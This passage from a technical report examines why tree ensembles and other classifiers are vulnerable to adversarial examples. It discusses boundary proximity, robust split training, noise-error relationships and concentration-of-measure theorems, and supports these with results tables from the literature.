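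Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that continuing to train image networks after the training loss had bottomed out could still raise test accuracy but severely damaged robustness. Smorodinsky and colleagues measure robustness on the training points, and their model is far too small to show what happens in image networks.

### What trees can test about gradient training

Random forests learn without gradients, yet small changes to their inputs can fool them too, so gradient training isn't necessary for adversarial examples. The results with cluster labels also show that gradient training doesn't always lead to fragile networks.

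Gradient boosting does use gradients, but with respect to the model's predictions, whereas network training uses gradients with respect to the weights. If an example has the label 1 and the model gives it a probability of 0.3, the next tree's target for that example is 0.7 (1 − 0.3) under the logistic loss. A greedy search then chooses the tree's splits. The theorems about ReLU networks don't cover this procedure. Boosting could still make trees more fragile. The boosted digit model had about half the adversarial distance of the forest, but the two models differ in too many other respects to attribute this to boosting.

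The proofs apply only to particular networks, so results on trees can't refute them. But considering trees on the same data helps separate the effect of the learning method from that of the data. In Vardi and colleagues' example, greedy splitting avoids the fragile solution. Every feature is either 0 or 28, so a tree that splits at midpoints, or a forest of such trees, puts all its thresholds at 14. Each training example is then 14 away from every threshold. An attacker has to cross at least one threshold to change the prediction, so the L2 distance is at least 14, as in the robust network. This also holds with only 260 of the examples, few enough for the theorem to apply.

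This depends on how the data line up with the axes. Rotating the examples in a random direction doesn't affect the theorem or the robust network's distance of 14, because they depend only on lengths and angles. But each example now has 784 features of typical size 1 instead of a single feature of size 28. A tree still tests one feature at a time. Where a split separates two leaves with different labels, a change of around 1, instead of 14, is typically enough to cross the threshold and flip the label. The tree would then also fail to find the robust solution, but because its splits are axis-parallel, not because of a bias toward small weights.

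## Boundary proximity and where trees place their thresholds

A tree is easier to fool when its thresholds lie closer to the data, whatever its gradient. The boundary-proximity account applies the same idea to every classifier, according to which inputs are vulnerable because the learned decision boundary passes close to them. This account doesn't depend on a slope or a minimum number of features, so tree ensembles can't refute it the way they refute the broader claims about linearity.

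The boundary-proximity account may be hard to refute, which is its main weakness. The adversarial distance of an input is its distance to the decision boundary, so "the boundary is close" and "a small change flips the prediction" are the same statement. The account explains adversarial examples only if it adds a reason why training leaves the boundary close to inputs whose classes are far apart.

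### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin observe that real images occupy a thin sheet within the space of all possible pixel values. The training examples determine where the boundary crosses this sheet but barely constrain its angle. A boundary that crosses at a shallow angle can separate the classes and still pass very close to most of the images.

A two-feature example shows this. Suppose x1 is −1 in one class and +1 in the other, while x2 stays within 0.001 of zero in both. The sign of x1 classifies every input correctly, and so does the sign of x1 + 100·x2, because the second term never exceeds 0.1 in magnitude. But the L2 distance from a typical input to the boundary is 1 for the first classifier and about 0.01 for the second. An attacker can fool the second classifier by changing x2 by about 0.01, which is ten times its largest magnitude in the data but only a hundredth of the change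 needed in x1.

Tanay and Griffin calculate how little such a tilt affects accuracy. For Gaussian data, let r be the variance along the direction of the tilt divided by the variance along the direction the classifier used before. Tilting a linear boundary from angle θ₁ to angle θ₂ then changes the labels of this share of inputs:

(1/π) · [arctan(√r · tan θ₂) − arctan(√r · tan θ₁)]

When r is one in a million, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the labels. The same tilt brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical input, because the distance is proportional to the cosine of the angle.

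A boundary can tilt with almost no loss of accuracy, but something still has to cause the tilt. Tanay and Griffin blame overfitting. They trained linear SVMs on handwritten 3s and 7s at seven levels of regularisation and measured the angle between each SVM's weights and those of a nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class with the closer average. The angle rose from about 4° with the strongest regularisation to about 83° with the weakest, and test error was lowest in between. At the three weakest levels, training error approached zero, test error rose, and the weights shifted towards directions in which the images hardly vary.

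But overfitting can't be the only cause, because another of their experiments produced a far more extreme tilt in an accurate classifier. Before training, they whitened the data, a common preprocessing step that rescales it to have equal variance in every direction. The resulting SVM had a test error of 1.5%, better than the 2.7% of their earlier, more heavily regularised SVM. Yet a change of the order of 10⁻¹⁸ was enough to fool it. Some directions had no real variance, only numerical rounding error, and whitening amplified this error until it dominated the weights.

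Tanay and Griffin worked out the mathematics only for linear classifiers. Because the noise-like changes that fool overfitted SVMs resemble those that fool GoogLeNet, they hypothesize that something similar happens in deep networks.

### Errors under random noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that adversarial examples have the same source as the mistakes image classifiers make on images with random noise. If random noise sometimes moves an image across the decision boundary, the boundary has to be fairly close.

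For a flat boundary, the relationship is exact. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel also has standard deviation σ along the line that leads straight to the boundary. If the boundary is at distance d, the noise crosses it with probability μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Solving for the distance gives

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ).

An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 therefore puts the boundary at an L2 distance of 0.23. In a small colour photograph with 3,072 features, the noise has a typical length of 5.54, so an attacker needs a change only about 1/24 as long as the noise. Nearly all of the noise is parallel to the boundary and doesn't move the image toward it.

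Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked how well the formula fits them. For test images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they found the noise level at which a network mislabelled 1% of the noisy copies. They then used a multi-step gradient attack to search for the nearest error. For most images, the nearest error was about as far away as the formula predicts. A network trained on adversarial examples deviated the most from the formula, and its errors were further away than predicted.

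These results make adversarial examples less mysterious, since we don't need isolated pockets or strange boundaries to explain how close they are. But the results only connect two measurements of the same boundary, so they don't explain why the boundary is close or why networks make so many errors in noise. Training on noisy images doesn't easily remove these errors. When Ford and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 photographs with noise of σ = 0.15, it classified 99.9% of the noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of the noisy test images.

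The formula depends on the shape of the boundary, not the score, so it can hold for trees too. A stump's score is a step, but its boundary is flat. In the two-tree model from the start of the report, only the threshold at x1 = 0.3 affects the label. Noise of σ = 0.05 flips the input at x1 = 0.2 about 2.3% of the time, and from this rate the formula gives the correct distance of 0.1. The formula is also roughly right for the hundred stumps with thresholds at 0.01. Noise of about σ = 0.036 flips the all-black image 1% of the time, which implies a distance of 0.08, and the true L2 distance is 0.07.

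The formula can also be badly wrong. Suppose the only region with the wrong label is a slab 0.001 thick at a distance of 0.01 from the input. Noise of σ = 0.1 lands in the slab about 0.4% of the time, so the formula puts the boundary at 0.27, which is 27 times the true distance. Large tree ensembles can contain many thin regions like this, where one tree's split changes the label and another tree's split soon changes it back, and noise tests would then make the ensembles look much safer than they are.

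Castiglione and colleagues' random changes flipped many of XGBoost's predictions on the salary data but few on the loan data. However, their budget was too large to test the formula.

Ford and colleagues found that the relationship breaks down on MNIST, the source of much of the evidence on trees. They tested a network that others had trained to resist small L-infinity changes to digits. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3, it classified 78.2% of images correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. The robust network seems to have learned to threshold its input, treating each pixel as either dark or light. This protects it from small changes to every pixel but not from noise that pushes some pixels past the threshold. Trees always threshold their inputs, so a large L-infinity distance on MNIST does not guarantee that a tree ensemble classifies noisy images well.

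### Split scores that ignore distance

Trees can't tilt their boundaries, because each split is at right angles to one feature's axis, but they can still split on a feature that barely varies. If x2 in the earlier two-feature example is changed to −0.001 in the first class and +0.001 in the second, a split at x1 = 0 and a split at x2 = 0 both separate the classes perfectly. The first split leaves inputs at a distance of 1 from the boundary, while the second leaves them only 0.001 away. Standard training doesn't favor the split with the larger distance.

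The cause is the score that ranks the candidate splits. For a single tree with two classes, a common score is the information gain, the amount by which a split reduces uncertainty about the label. It depends on four counts: the number of examples of each class that reach the split, and the number of each that go left. In XGBoost, the score is

½ · [G_L² / (H_L + λ) + G_R² / (H_R + λ) − G² / (H + λ)] − γ.

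Here G and H are the sums of the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the model's output, taken over the examples at the split. The subscripts L and R restrict the sums to the examples that go left or right, and λ and γ are penalties on complex trees. In both scores, an example's feature value matters only because it determines which side the example falls on. An example 0.001 from the threshold counts as much as one 0.5 away. Chen and colleagues point out in their paper on robust trees that most tree-learning algorithms ignore these distances.

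Distance does affect where the threshold goes when the algorithm puts it halfway between two neighbouring values, but this gives little protection in a large dataset, where neighbouring values are close together. If a pixel's darkest non-black shade in the training images is 1/255, the split that separates black from everything else lies at about 0.002, and an attacker can cross it by brightening a black pixel by one shade of grey.

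Such splits are hard to avoid on MNIST. More than 80% of its pixel values are exactly 0 or 1, so for many pixels, thresholds at 0.01 and 0.5 divide most of the training images in the same way. The two thresholds score differently only because of the few images in which the pixel is grey, and a trivial advantage on those images can put the threshold right next to 0, the value of a black pixel.

Andriushchenko and Hein plotted the thresholds of boosted trees trained to distinguish 2s from 6s. The ordinary model's thresholds were concentrated close to 0 and 1. In a model they trained for robustness with a budget of 0.3, almost all thresholds lay between 0.3 and 0.7. Within this budget, an attacker can raise a black pixel only to 0.3 and lower a white one only to 0.7, so neither change can cross a threshold between those values.

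A third model, which Andriushchenko and Hein trained on a mixture of ordinary images and adversarial examples, doesn't fit this pattern. Its thresholds also lay close to 0 and 1, yet its robust test error was 15.1%, compared with 89.6% for the ordinary model. Threshold positions therefore can't fully explain the vulnerability. The plot shows how many thresholds lie at each value, but not how much the score changes at each one or which inputs are near it. A threshold at 0.95, for example, is close to white pixels but far from black ones. Training on the mixture may have changed the balance of votes so that the thresholds an attacker could reach no longer decided the label.

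### Moving the thresholds

If split scores that ignore distance make trees fragile, a score that accounts for distance should make them more robust. Chen and colleagues tested this with a score that treats every example within ε of a candidate threshold as ambiguous, because an attacker could push it to either side. This robust score is the lowest ordinary score the attacker could cause by moving the ambiguous examples, and the algorithm picks the split with the highest robust score. With ε = 0, the method is the same as ordinary training.

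They illustrate the idea with ten points and two possible splits. The horizontal split classifies eight of the ten correctly, but every point lies within ε of it, so an attacker can make it misclassify all ten. The vertical split classifies only seven correctly, but those seven stay correct after any allowed change. Ordinary training picks the horizontal split, and robust training picks the vertical one.

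Finding the exact worst case is too slow because each ambiguous example can go either way, so the number of combinations grows exponentially. For information gain, Chen and colleagues move ambiguous examples until the share of each class that goes left is as close to equal as possible, since a split that sends equal shares of both classes left gives no information about the label. For boosted trees, they compute the score for four cases (no example moves, all ambiguous examples go left, all go right, or all switch sides) and take the lowest.

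The next table gives the exact average L-infinity distances from Chen and colleagues' verification paper for boosted models with ordinary and robust splits. Each average for the ten digits, the clothing images, HIGGS and covtype covers 50 inputs.

| Dataset | Training ε | Distance, ordinary | Distance, robust | Ratio | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (ten digits) | 0.3 | 0.011 | 0.264 | 24 | 98.0% | 98.0% |
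| webspam | 0.05 | 0.00076 | 0.015 | 20 | 99.2% | 98.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 0.014 | 0.091 | 6.5 | 90.3% | 90.3% |
| MNIST 2 versus 6 | 0.3 | 0.057 | 0.313 | 5.5 | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| HIGGS | 0.05 | 0.0028 | 0.0084 | 3.0 | 76.0% | 70.9% |
| diabetes | 0.2 | 0.049 | 0.112 | 2.3 | 77.3% | 78.6% |
| breast-cancer | 0.3 | 0.210 | 0.400 | 1.9 | 96.4% | 97.8% |
| covtype | 0.2 | 0.028 | 0.046 | 1.6 | 87.7% | 84.7% |
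| ijcnn1 | 0.1 | 0.030 | 0.036 | 1.2 | 98.0% | 95.9% |

The most striking result is the ten-digit one, where both models have the same number of trees, maximum depth and accuracy, but fooling the robust one takes a change of about 67 shades of grey instead of three. A guaranteed lower bound on the robust model's distance also averaged 0.264 over 500 digits, so the small sample isn't a problem here. The task therefore doesn't require the boundary to lie as close to the digits as ordinary training puts it. Cheng and colleagues' attack would have shown only about a fivefold increase in distance, because it overstated the ordinary model's distance much more than the robust model's.

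Robust splits also made other kinds of tree models harder to fool. In the paper on robust trees, the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example rose from 0.121 to 0.341 for a forest that distinguishes 2s from 6s, and accuracy rose from 98.3% to 98.6%. For a single tree on the diabetes data, the distance rose from 0.060 to 0.203, but accuracy fell from 74.7% to 68.8%. Making ordinary trees shallower did not give the same protection, since the robust models on MNIST were much harder to fool than ordinary ones of any depth the researchers tried.

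Andriushchenko and Hein choose each new tree to reduce the worst-case loss of the whole ensemble, a more thorough change to training than that of Chen and colleagues, who look at the worst case for one split at a time. They can compute this loss exactly for stumps. For deeper trees, they minimise an upper bound on it, calculated by adding up each tree's worst output. When several thresholds give a stump the same worst-case loss, they pick the middle one, so distance breaks a tie that ordinary training leaves to chance. The table compares boosted trees of depth 4.

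| Data (L-infinity budget) | Robust test error, ordinary training | Robust test error, robust training | Test error, ordinary training | Test error, robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 2 versus 6 (0.3) | 89.6% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Sandals versus sneakers (0.1) | 99.8% | 8.0% | 1.7% | 3.6% |
| breast-cancer (0.3) | 81.0% | 6.6% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| diabetes (0.05) | 55.2% | 35.7% | 22.7% | 27.3% |
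| 100 km/h versus roadworks signs (8/255) | 6.0% | 4.7% | 0.9% | 2.6% |
| 30 versus 70 km/h signs (8/255) | 31.4% | 20.9% | 14.2% | 13.8% |

On the 2s and 6s, an attacker could cause additional errors on 89% of images with the ordinary model but on only 3% with the robust one, whose ordinary test error was 0.3 percentage points higher. The improvement was much smaller for the roadworks signs, where few thresholds within the attacker's reach can have affected the ordinary model's predictions.

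### Data with no room for the boundary

Black and white pixels have a wide empty gap between their values, so a threshold can be moved to the middle of the gap with almost no loss of accuracy. Many tabular features have no such gap. If a feature's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, any threshold away from the ends has 10% of the examples within 0.05 of it. If a typical input's prediction depends on twenty such thresholds on independent features, the chance that all of them are more than 0.05 away is only 12%. No choice of thresholds can keep them all far from the data, though crossing one doesn't necessarily change the label.

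HIGGS, whose two classes seem to overlap a lot, looks like a case of this kind. Robust splitting tripled the distance, a bigger relative gain than on four of the other datasets, but the new distance of 0.0084 was only a sixth of the training budget. Accuracy fell by about five percentage points. On the ten digits, by contrast, the final distance was 88% of the training budget.

Overlapping classes can't explain every poor result. The ordinary ijcnn1 model is 98.0% accurate, so its classes are easy to separate, but robust splitting increased the distance by only a fifth and lowered accuracy to 95.9%. The method worked better on webspam, which is also tabular. The distance there grew twentyfold while accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points, though the distance remained small in absolute terms.

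Chandra and colleagues offer a way to check whether the training data justify a close boundary. They took a boosted ijcnn1 model that Chen and colleagues had published and found 258 test inputs with an adversarial example very close by. They then looked at the labels of the training examples in the same small neighbourhoods:

- Around 35 of the inputs, there were training examples of both classes, so some boundary had to pass through the neighbourhood.
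- Around 137, all the nearby training examples had the same label.
- Around the other 86, there weren't enough training examples to judge.

In more than half of the cases, then, the model had a boundary where the nearby training examples did not justify one. But the share of vulnerable inputs with training examples of both classes nearby ranged from none to all across the ten models tested.

The sudden dips and rises that Chandra and colleagues call glitches are a special case of badly placed thresholds. The prediction can flip and flip back as one feature increases slightly only if the model has two thresholds on that feature within a tiny range, with opposite effects on the score. Chandra and colleagues conjecture that most glitches occur where training data are scarce, but they haven't tested this. If they are right, glitches resemble tilted boundaries, which also pass close to the data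 where the training examples don't constrain them.

### Why training against few-pixel attacks backfired

Kantchelian and colleagues' retraining on few-pixel attacks, by contrast, made their boosted digit model easier to fool in every norm except L0.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the order of training is the cause. Boosting never revises a tree after adding it, so the first trees, trained on few adversarial examples, stay in the model as weak points. In a neural network, later training can change every weight. Chen and colleagues' method makes each tree robust from the first split, and although they designed it for L-infinity changes, it also raised the L1 distance on 2s and 6s from 0.721 to 1.843.

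Weak early trees can't be the full explanation. They might explain why retraining failed to help, but not why it did harm. Andriushchenko and Hein also added adversarial examples round by round and kept the early trees in the model, but they used L-infinity examples, and the robust test error fell from 89.6% to 15.1%.

The choice of norm probably matters more. An L0 attacker can change a pixel by any amount, so retraining on its examples rewards a model for spreading its votes over more pixels but not for moving its thresholds away from the data. Ordinary split scores can then put the new thresholds close to the pixel values for black or white, where each one may help an L-infinity attacker. Checking this would require comparing the thresholds before and after retraining.

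### From split scores to a general account

Only the experiments with robust splits identify a cause of boundary proximity that researchers can change, but they don't isolate the effect of threshold position. Robust training also affects which features the trees use and how much each leaf contributes, and Chen and colleagues found that it produces simpler boundaries. It also optimises for something very close to the distance that the researchers then measure, so that distance should improve somewhat. A cleaner test would be to move each threshold in an ordinary trained ensemble to the middle of the widest nearby gap in the data, leaving everything else unchanged.

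Even a clean result would be about split scores, which neural networks don't have. One could try to generalise it to the claim that training rewards correct labels regardless of how far the inputs are from the boundary. That is true of information gain but only partly true of networks. Their usual loss depends on the output score, which can be high even near the boundary if the slope is steep.

Support vector machines don't fit this generalisation. An SVM without regularisation chooses the boundary that is as far as possible from the nearest training example, so its training does reward distance. Yet in Tanay and Griffin's toy problem with 5% noise images, barely perceptible changes could fool the unregularised SVM. To get every noise image on the correct side, the SVM had to tilt the boundary so far that it ended up close to all the ordinary images as well.

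Trees, linear models and ReLU networks can all have boundaries close to the data, but for different reasons. In trees the cause is a split score that ignores distance, in linear models it is overfitting or careless rescaling, and in ReLU networks it may be a bias towards small weights. The evidence from trees is the most direct, because changing the split score moved the boundary 24 times further from the digits without any loss of accuracy. On HIGGS and ijcnn1, where the boundary stayed close, we can't tell whether a better training method would have moved it or whether the data rule out a more distant boundary.

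## Concentration of measure and whether small distances are unavoidable

Some theorems imply that no training method could keep errors far from the data, at least for inputs with many features. They rely on concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional distributions, most points lie close to any region that isn't very small. A classifier's errors form such a region, so most of the inputs it gets right would have an error nearby. This argument uses only the size of the error region, not how the classifier computes its score, so it applies to both trees and networks.

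### How close a 1% error region must be

The simplest case is Gaussian data with n independent features, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let μ(E) be the probability that a random input falls in the error region E, and let E_ε be the set of all inputs within an L2 distance ε of that region. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality is

μ(E_ε) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ(E)) + ε),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. If the error rate is 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. Setting ε to 2.33 makes the right-hand side Φ(0), or 50%, so at least half of all inputs lie within 2.33 of an error. At 4.65, the share is 99%.

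A typical input with 784 features lies about √784 = 28 from the centre, so a change of 2.33 is about 8% of that distance. With 78,400 features, the typical distance is 280, and the same change is less than 1% of it.

Ford and colleagues explain that half-spaces, which consist of everything on one side of a flat boundary, grow least when expanded. A half-space that starts 2.33 from the centre contains 1% of the inputs, however many features there are, because the data have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Half of the inputs lie on the same side of the centre as the half-space, so they are at most 2.33 from the half-space. An error region of any other shape that contains 1% of the inputs is within 2.33 of at least half of all inputs.

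This distance grows slowly as accuracy improves. With one error in a million, it is 4.75, so cutting the error rate by a factor of 10,000 only doubles it. If a classifier makes no errors, the inequality sets no limit on the distance.

### Limits for classifiers that make errors

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) proved a similar limit for a classifier that has to decide which of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, a point is on. The points are spread evenly over each sphere. If the classifier misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average L2 distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most of order Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where n is the number of dimensions. With 500 dimensions and a 1% error rate, that is about 0.10, while two random points on the inner sphere are typically 1.41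 apart. For a given error rate, the average distance is largest when the errors form a round cap, but in 500 dimensions even a cap covering 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator, near which most of the surface lies.

Their experiments came close to this limit. A ReLU network trained on 50 million points made no mistakes on another 20 million, yet an attack found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18. The formula gives about 0.23 for an error rate of one in ten million.

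However, a simpler network that squares its hidden units learned a perfect boundary from the same amount of data and had no adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) also constructs a robust classifier for this dataset. The theorem links the distance to the error rate but doesn't show that errors are inevitable.

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended the argument to any distribution that concentrates, with distance measured in the metric in which it concentrates. Let α(b) be the largest share of inputs that can lie further than b from a region containing at least half of all inputs. If a classifier's error rate is above α(b), more than half of all inputs lie within b of a misclassified input.

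The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at least half of the inputs were further than b from every error. Then at most a share α(b) of all inputs could be further than b from all of them. But the error region is larger than α(b), so some error would be within b of one of these inputs, which contradicts the assumption.

One of their examples covers independent features with any distribution, with distance measured in the L0 norm. At least 1 − e^(−b²/n)/μ(E) of the inputs are within b changed features of an error. With 784 features and a 1% error rate, 65 changes are enough for at least half of the inputs. Kantchelian and colleagues' boosted digit model needed a median of only 8 changed pixels. The theorem is compatible with this number but doesn't explain why it is so small. The example also assumes independent features, and neighbouring pixels aren't independent.

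### Limits for perfect classifiers

Two other theorems use the sizes of the regions that a classifier assigns to each label instead of the size of its error region, so they apply even to classifiers that make no mistakes.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a smooth generator produces the images. It draws d independent Gaussian numbers and turns them into an image. In the simplest version, changing these numbers by an L2 distance t changes the image by at most L·t, in any chosen norm. If no label covers more than half of the images, the share of images whose label flips after some change of size η or less is at least

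1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/(2L²)).

For η = 2L, that is 83%. If L is 1 and the images have a typical length of 10, as vectors of 100 standard Gaussian numbers do, a change of size η = 2 is a fifth of an image's typical length.

The changed image in this theorem is also an output of the generator, so it may belong to the new class, in which case a perfect classifier would be right to change its label. Fawzi and colleagues point out that the theorem would apply to human vision too. If human vision is robust to small changes, a smooth generator with many dimensions can't be a good model of natural images.

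They also proved a result about transfer. If two classifiers, such as a forest and a network, disagree on at most a share δ of the images, then a single change of size η flips both of them on a share of images at most 2δ below the one in the formula above.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, assume only that pixels run from 0 to 1 and that the probability density of a class never exceeds some value U, which is 1 for uniform noise. For a label that covers at most half of the cube of possible images, they proved that at least

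1 − U · exp(−2πε²)/(2πε)

of the images in the class are either misclassified or have an adversarial example within an L2 distance of ε. They proved similar results for the L1 and L0 norms.

For uniform noise, a change of size 1 is enough to cause a misclassification for 99.97% of the images, although opposite corners of a 784-dimensional cube are 28 apart. But real images are very different from noise. If a class filled only half of each pixel's range, its density would be 2⁷⁸⁴, and the theorem would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 9.3. For the boosted model for 2s and 6s, the average L2 distance to an adversarial example is 0.182, far below that.

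### The shape of the error region

Most exact adversarial distances for trees use the L-infinity norm, where concentration is a much weaker explanation. Shafahi and colleagues found that their bound for the cube becomes nearly useless in this norm, and that some regions do grow as slowly as the bound allows. For example, a decision stump with its threshold at 0.5 splits the cube in half, and only 2% of uniformly random inputs lie within 0.01 of that threshold, whether there are 8 features or 784.

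The same is true of Gaussian data. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) proved that the isoperimetric inequality also holds for L-infinity changes, with the same formula. In this norm, the error region that grows least is a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to one feature's axis, the kind of region a stump cuts off.

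If a half-space that depends on only one feature contains 1% of the inputs, the median L-infinity distance to it is 2.33 standard deviations of that feature, which is a large change. If the half-space instead depends equally on all 784 features, the median distance is 2.33/28, or 0.083 standard deviations. Both regions have the same probability, but the first is 28 times as far away. So concentration doesn't make small L-infinity distances unavoidable, even for Gaussian data with many features.

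Fawzi and colleagues describe a much worse shape, in which labels alternate between the unit cubes of the generator's input space, like the squares of a checkerboard. With 100 dimensions, at least 99% of inputs lie within an L2 distance of 0.05 of the other label. If a single flat boundary divided the same space in half, only 4% would be that close. Tree ensembles also divide the input space into boxes, and neighbouring boxes can have different labels. Experiments would have to show how closely their trained boundaries resemble a checkerboard, but the example shows that a classifier can be far more fragile than concentration requires.

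### Two tree models with the same error rate

Chen and colleagues' ordinary and robust boosted models for the ten digits directly test the concentration-of-measure account. The models are equally accurate, but fooling the robust one takes an average L-infinity change 24 times as large. Any upper limit on these distances that depends only on the data and the error rate must be the same for both models, so it can't explain the difference, and it must be high enough to allow the robust model's distances.

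Concentration could still explain why the robust model's distances aren't even larger. To find out, one has to measure how strongly real images concentrate.

### Measuring concentration in real images

The task is to find the error region of a given size that grows least when expanded. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) searched for such regions using one set of images and measured their growth on another. For L-infinity changes, they covered dense clusters of images with boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. A decision tree could represent such a region exactly. Prescott and colleagues later searched among half-spaces instead.

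Apart from sampling error, each region found shows that the data allow at least that much robustness, so a better search can only raise the estimate of achievable robustness. The table gives the share of test images in the error region before and after expansion.

| Images | L-infinity budget | Boxes | Half-spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.23% → 3.64% | 1.22% → 1.35% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.15% → 7.24% | 1.25% → 1.75% |
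| MNIST | 0.4 | 1.21% → 9.92% | 1.27% → 1.98% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 5.92% → 11.56% | 5.33% → 6.04% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 | 6.13% → 17.46% | 5.24% → 8.01% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.01 | 8.83% → 10.17% | 5.23% → 5.56% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5.94% → 18.13% | 5.22% → 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5.28% → 28.83% | 5.19% → 7.34% |

The box estimates made one adversarially trained digit network look almost as robust as possible. Its error rate rose from 1.2% without an attack to 10.7% with an attack budget of 0.3, while the best box region of similar initial size grew to 8.3% under the same budget. The half-space estimate was only 1.75%, so most of the apparent limit on robustness came from the box search method.

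The robust trees also have room to improve. Chen and colleagues could guarantee that a robustly trained model with 200 trees classifies at least 78% of the test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.2. Concentration alone would allow a model with a slightly lower ordinary error rate to classify more than 98% correctly under the same changes.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for error regions that are far from the digits in the L2 norm. They found a half-space, facing the direction in which the digits vary most, that contains 1% of MNIST images and lies an average of 6.59 from the test images. For an ordinary convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance from a test image to the nearest error was only about 1.3. Another half-space, facing a direction in which the digits hardly vary, contains only 0.01% of the images but is an average of 0.084 away. This smaller region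 is almost 80 times closer than the first half-space, as one would expect from Tanay and Griffin's account of tilted boundaries.

The limits that Fawzi and colleagues computed for generated images are also much higher than the distances they measured. For CIFAR-10, the limit on the distance within which a quarter of the images change label was 10% of an image's typical length. The measured distance was about 0.02% for two ordinary networks and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, concludes that the sphere theorem probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

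### Whether the classes are far enough apart

The estimates by Mahloujifar and colleagues and by Prescott and colleagues don't establish that robust classification is possible unless we also assume that the true classes are well separated. The estimates count a changed image as an error only if the classifier's label differs from the true label after the change. The hypothetical best classifier is right everywhere outside the error region, so its label changes there wherever the true label does. If the true classes were very close together, small changes would still flip this classifier's predictions. Mahloujifar and colleagues mention a general belief that small changes preserve the true class, but they don't test it.

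The robust tree results provide some evidence on whether small distances are unavoidable. Suppose a model correctly labels an image of a 2 and an image of a 6 under every L-infinity change of up to 0.3. Then at least one pixel must differ by more than 0.6 between the two images. Otherwise, the image halfway between them would be within 0.3 of both, and the model would have to give it two labels.

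Andriushchenko and Hein's robust trees meet this standard on 96.2% of the test images of 2s and 6s, so every 2 in this group is more than 0.6 away from every 6. By the same argument, 92% of the sandals and sneakers form two groups more than 0.2 apart. These gaps are more than wide enough for a boundary further from the data than the ones ordinary training produces. We can't use this argument to show similar gaps between classes of photographs, because the trees mislabelled most of the CIFAR-10 images even before an attack.

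### Harder data and larger budgets

Even if these results hold for digits and clothing, the limits from concentration could still matter for more varied images, and Shafahi and colleagues offer some support for this. They enlarged MNIST digits to 56 × 56 pixels, which gave them about as many features as CIFAR-10 photographs, and both datasets have ten classes. Networks trained on the photographs were still far easier to fool than networks trained on the enlarged digits, with or without adversarial training.

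Shafahi and colleagues suggest that the limit is lower for the photographs because their neighbouring pixels are less correlated. The images in a class are then more spread out, which makes U smaller and the theorem stronger. Adding pixels doesn't have this effect on its own. They proved that replacing each pixel with a b × b block of copies multiplies the L2 limit by b, and the length of the image grows by the same factor.

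They also suspect that adversarially trained digit networks are close to their limit. As the budget grew, these networks changed abruptly from robust to vulnerable, and the critical budget doubled when the images became twice as wide. The doubling is weak evidence, because a training method that always reached half the limit would show it too. Gilmer and colleagues cite a more informative number, an average L2 distance of about 5.0 for an adversarially trained network, which isn't far below 6.59. However, they expect the network's true distance to be smaller, and other error regions could be further away than their half-space.

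For CIFAR-10, the half-space estimates give little sign of a practical limit on robustness. A region containing 5.2% of the photographs grows to only 7.3% with a budget of 16/255, while the adversarially trained network in Mahloujifar and colleagues' comparison misclassified 53% under attack with half that budget. The network also started with a higher error rate, 12.7% without an attack, but a box region of about that size still grew to only 29%. Neither paper shows that training could find a classifier with such a favourable error region, so the network's remaining errors could be due to another obstacle, such as too little data.

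No classifier can be robust on images from two classes at an L-infinity budget of 0.5, because an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey. But this budget is almost twice the robust digit model's average adversarial distance and about 45 times the ordinary model's.

Concentration of measure can also apply to a model's weights rather than its data. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that various convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples, using an isoperimetric inequality for the set of rotations in d dimensions. The proof does not cover trained networks or trees.

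### Datasets with few features

Concentration makes distances small relative to the length of the inputs only when there are many dimensions. With eight Gaussian features, a typical input is about 2.8 from the centre, so a change of 2.33 is most of that distance. In their sphere experiments, Gilmer and colleagues found no errors when they attacked networks trained on data with fewer than 100 dimensions.

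Yet Chen and colleagues' boosted model for the eight-feature cod-rna dataset has an average L-infinity distance of only 0.034. Its error rate is 3.5%, so if the features were independent and Gaussian, at least half of the inputs would lie within 1.81 standard deviations of an error. Concentration would force distances as small as 0.034 only if every feature's standard deviation were at most about 2% of its range. Extreme values can stretch a feature's range that much, but this would have to happen for all eight features.

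Overlapping classes may set a different limit on datasets such as HIGGS. The theorems about error regions don't cover this case, because they assume that every input has a single true label.

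## Non-robust features in trees

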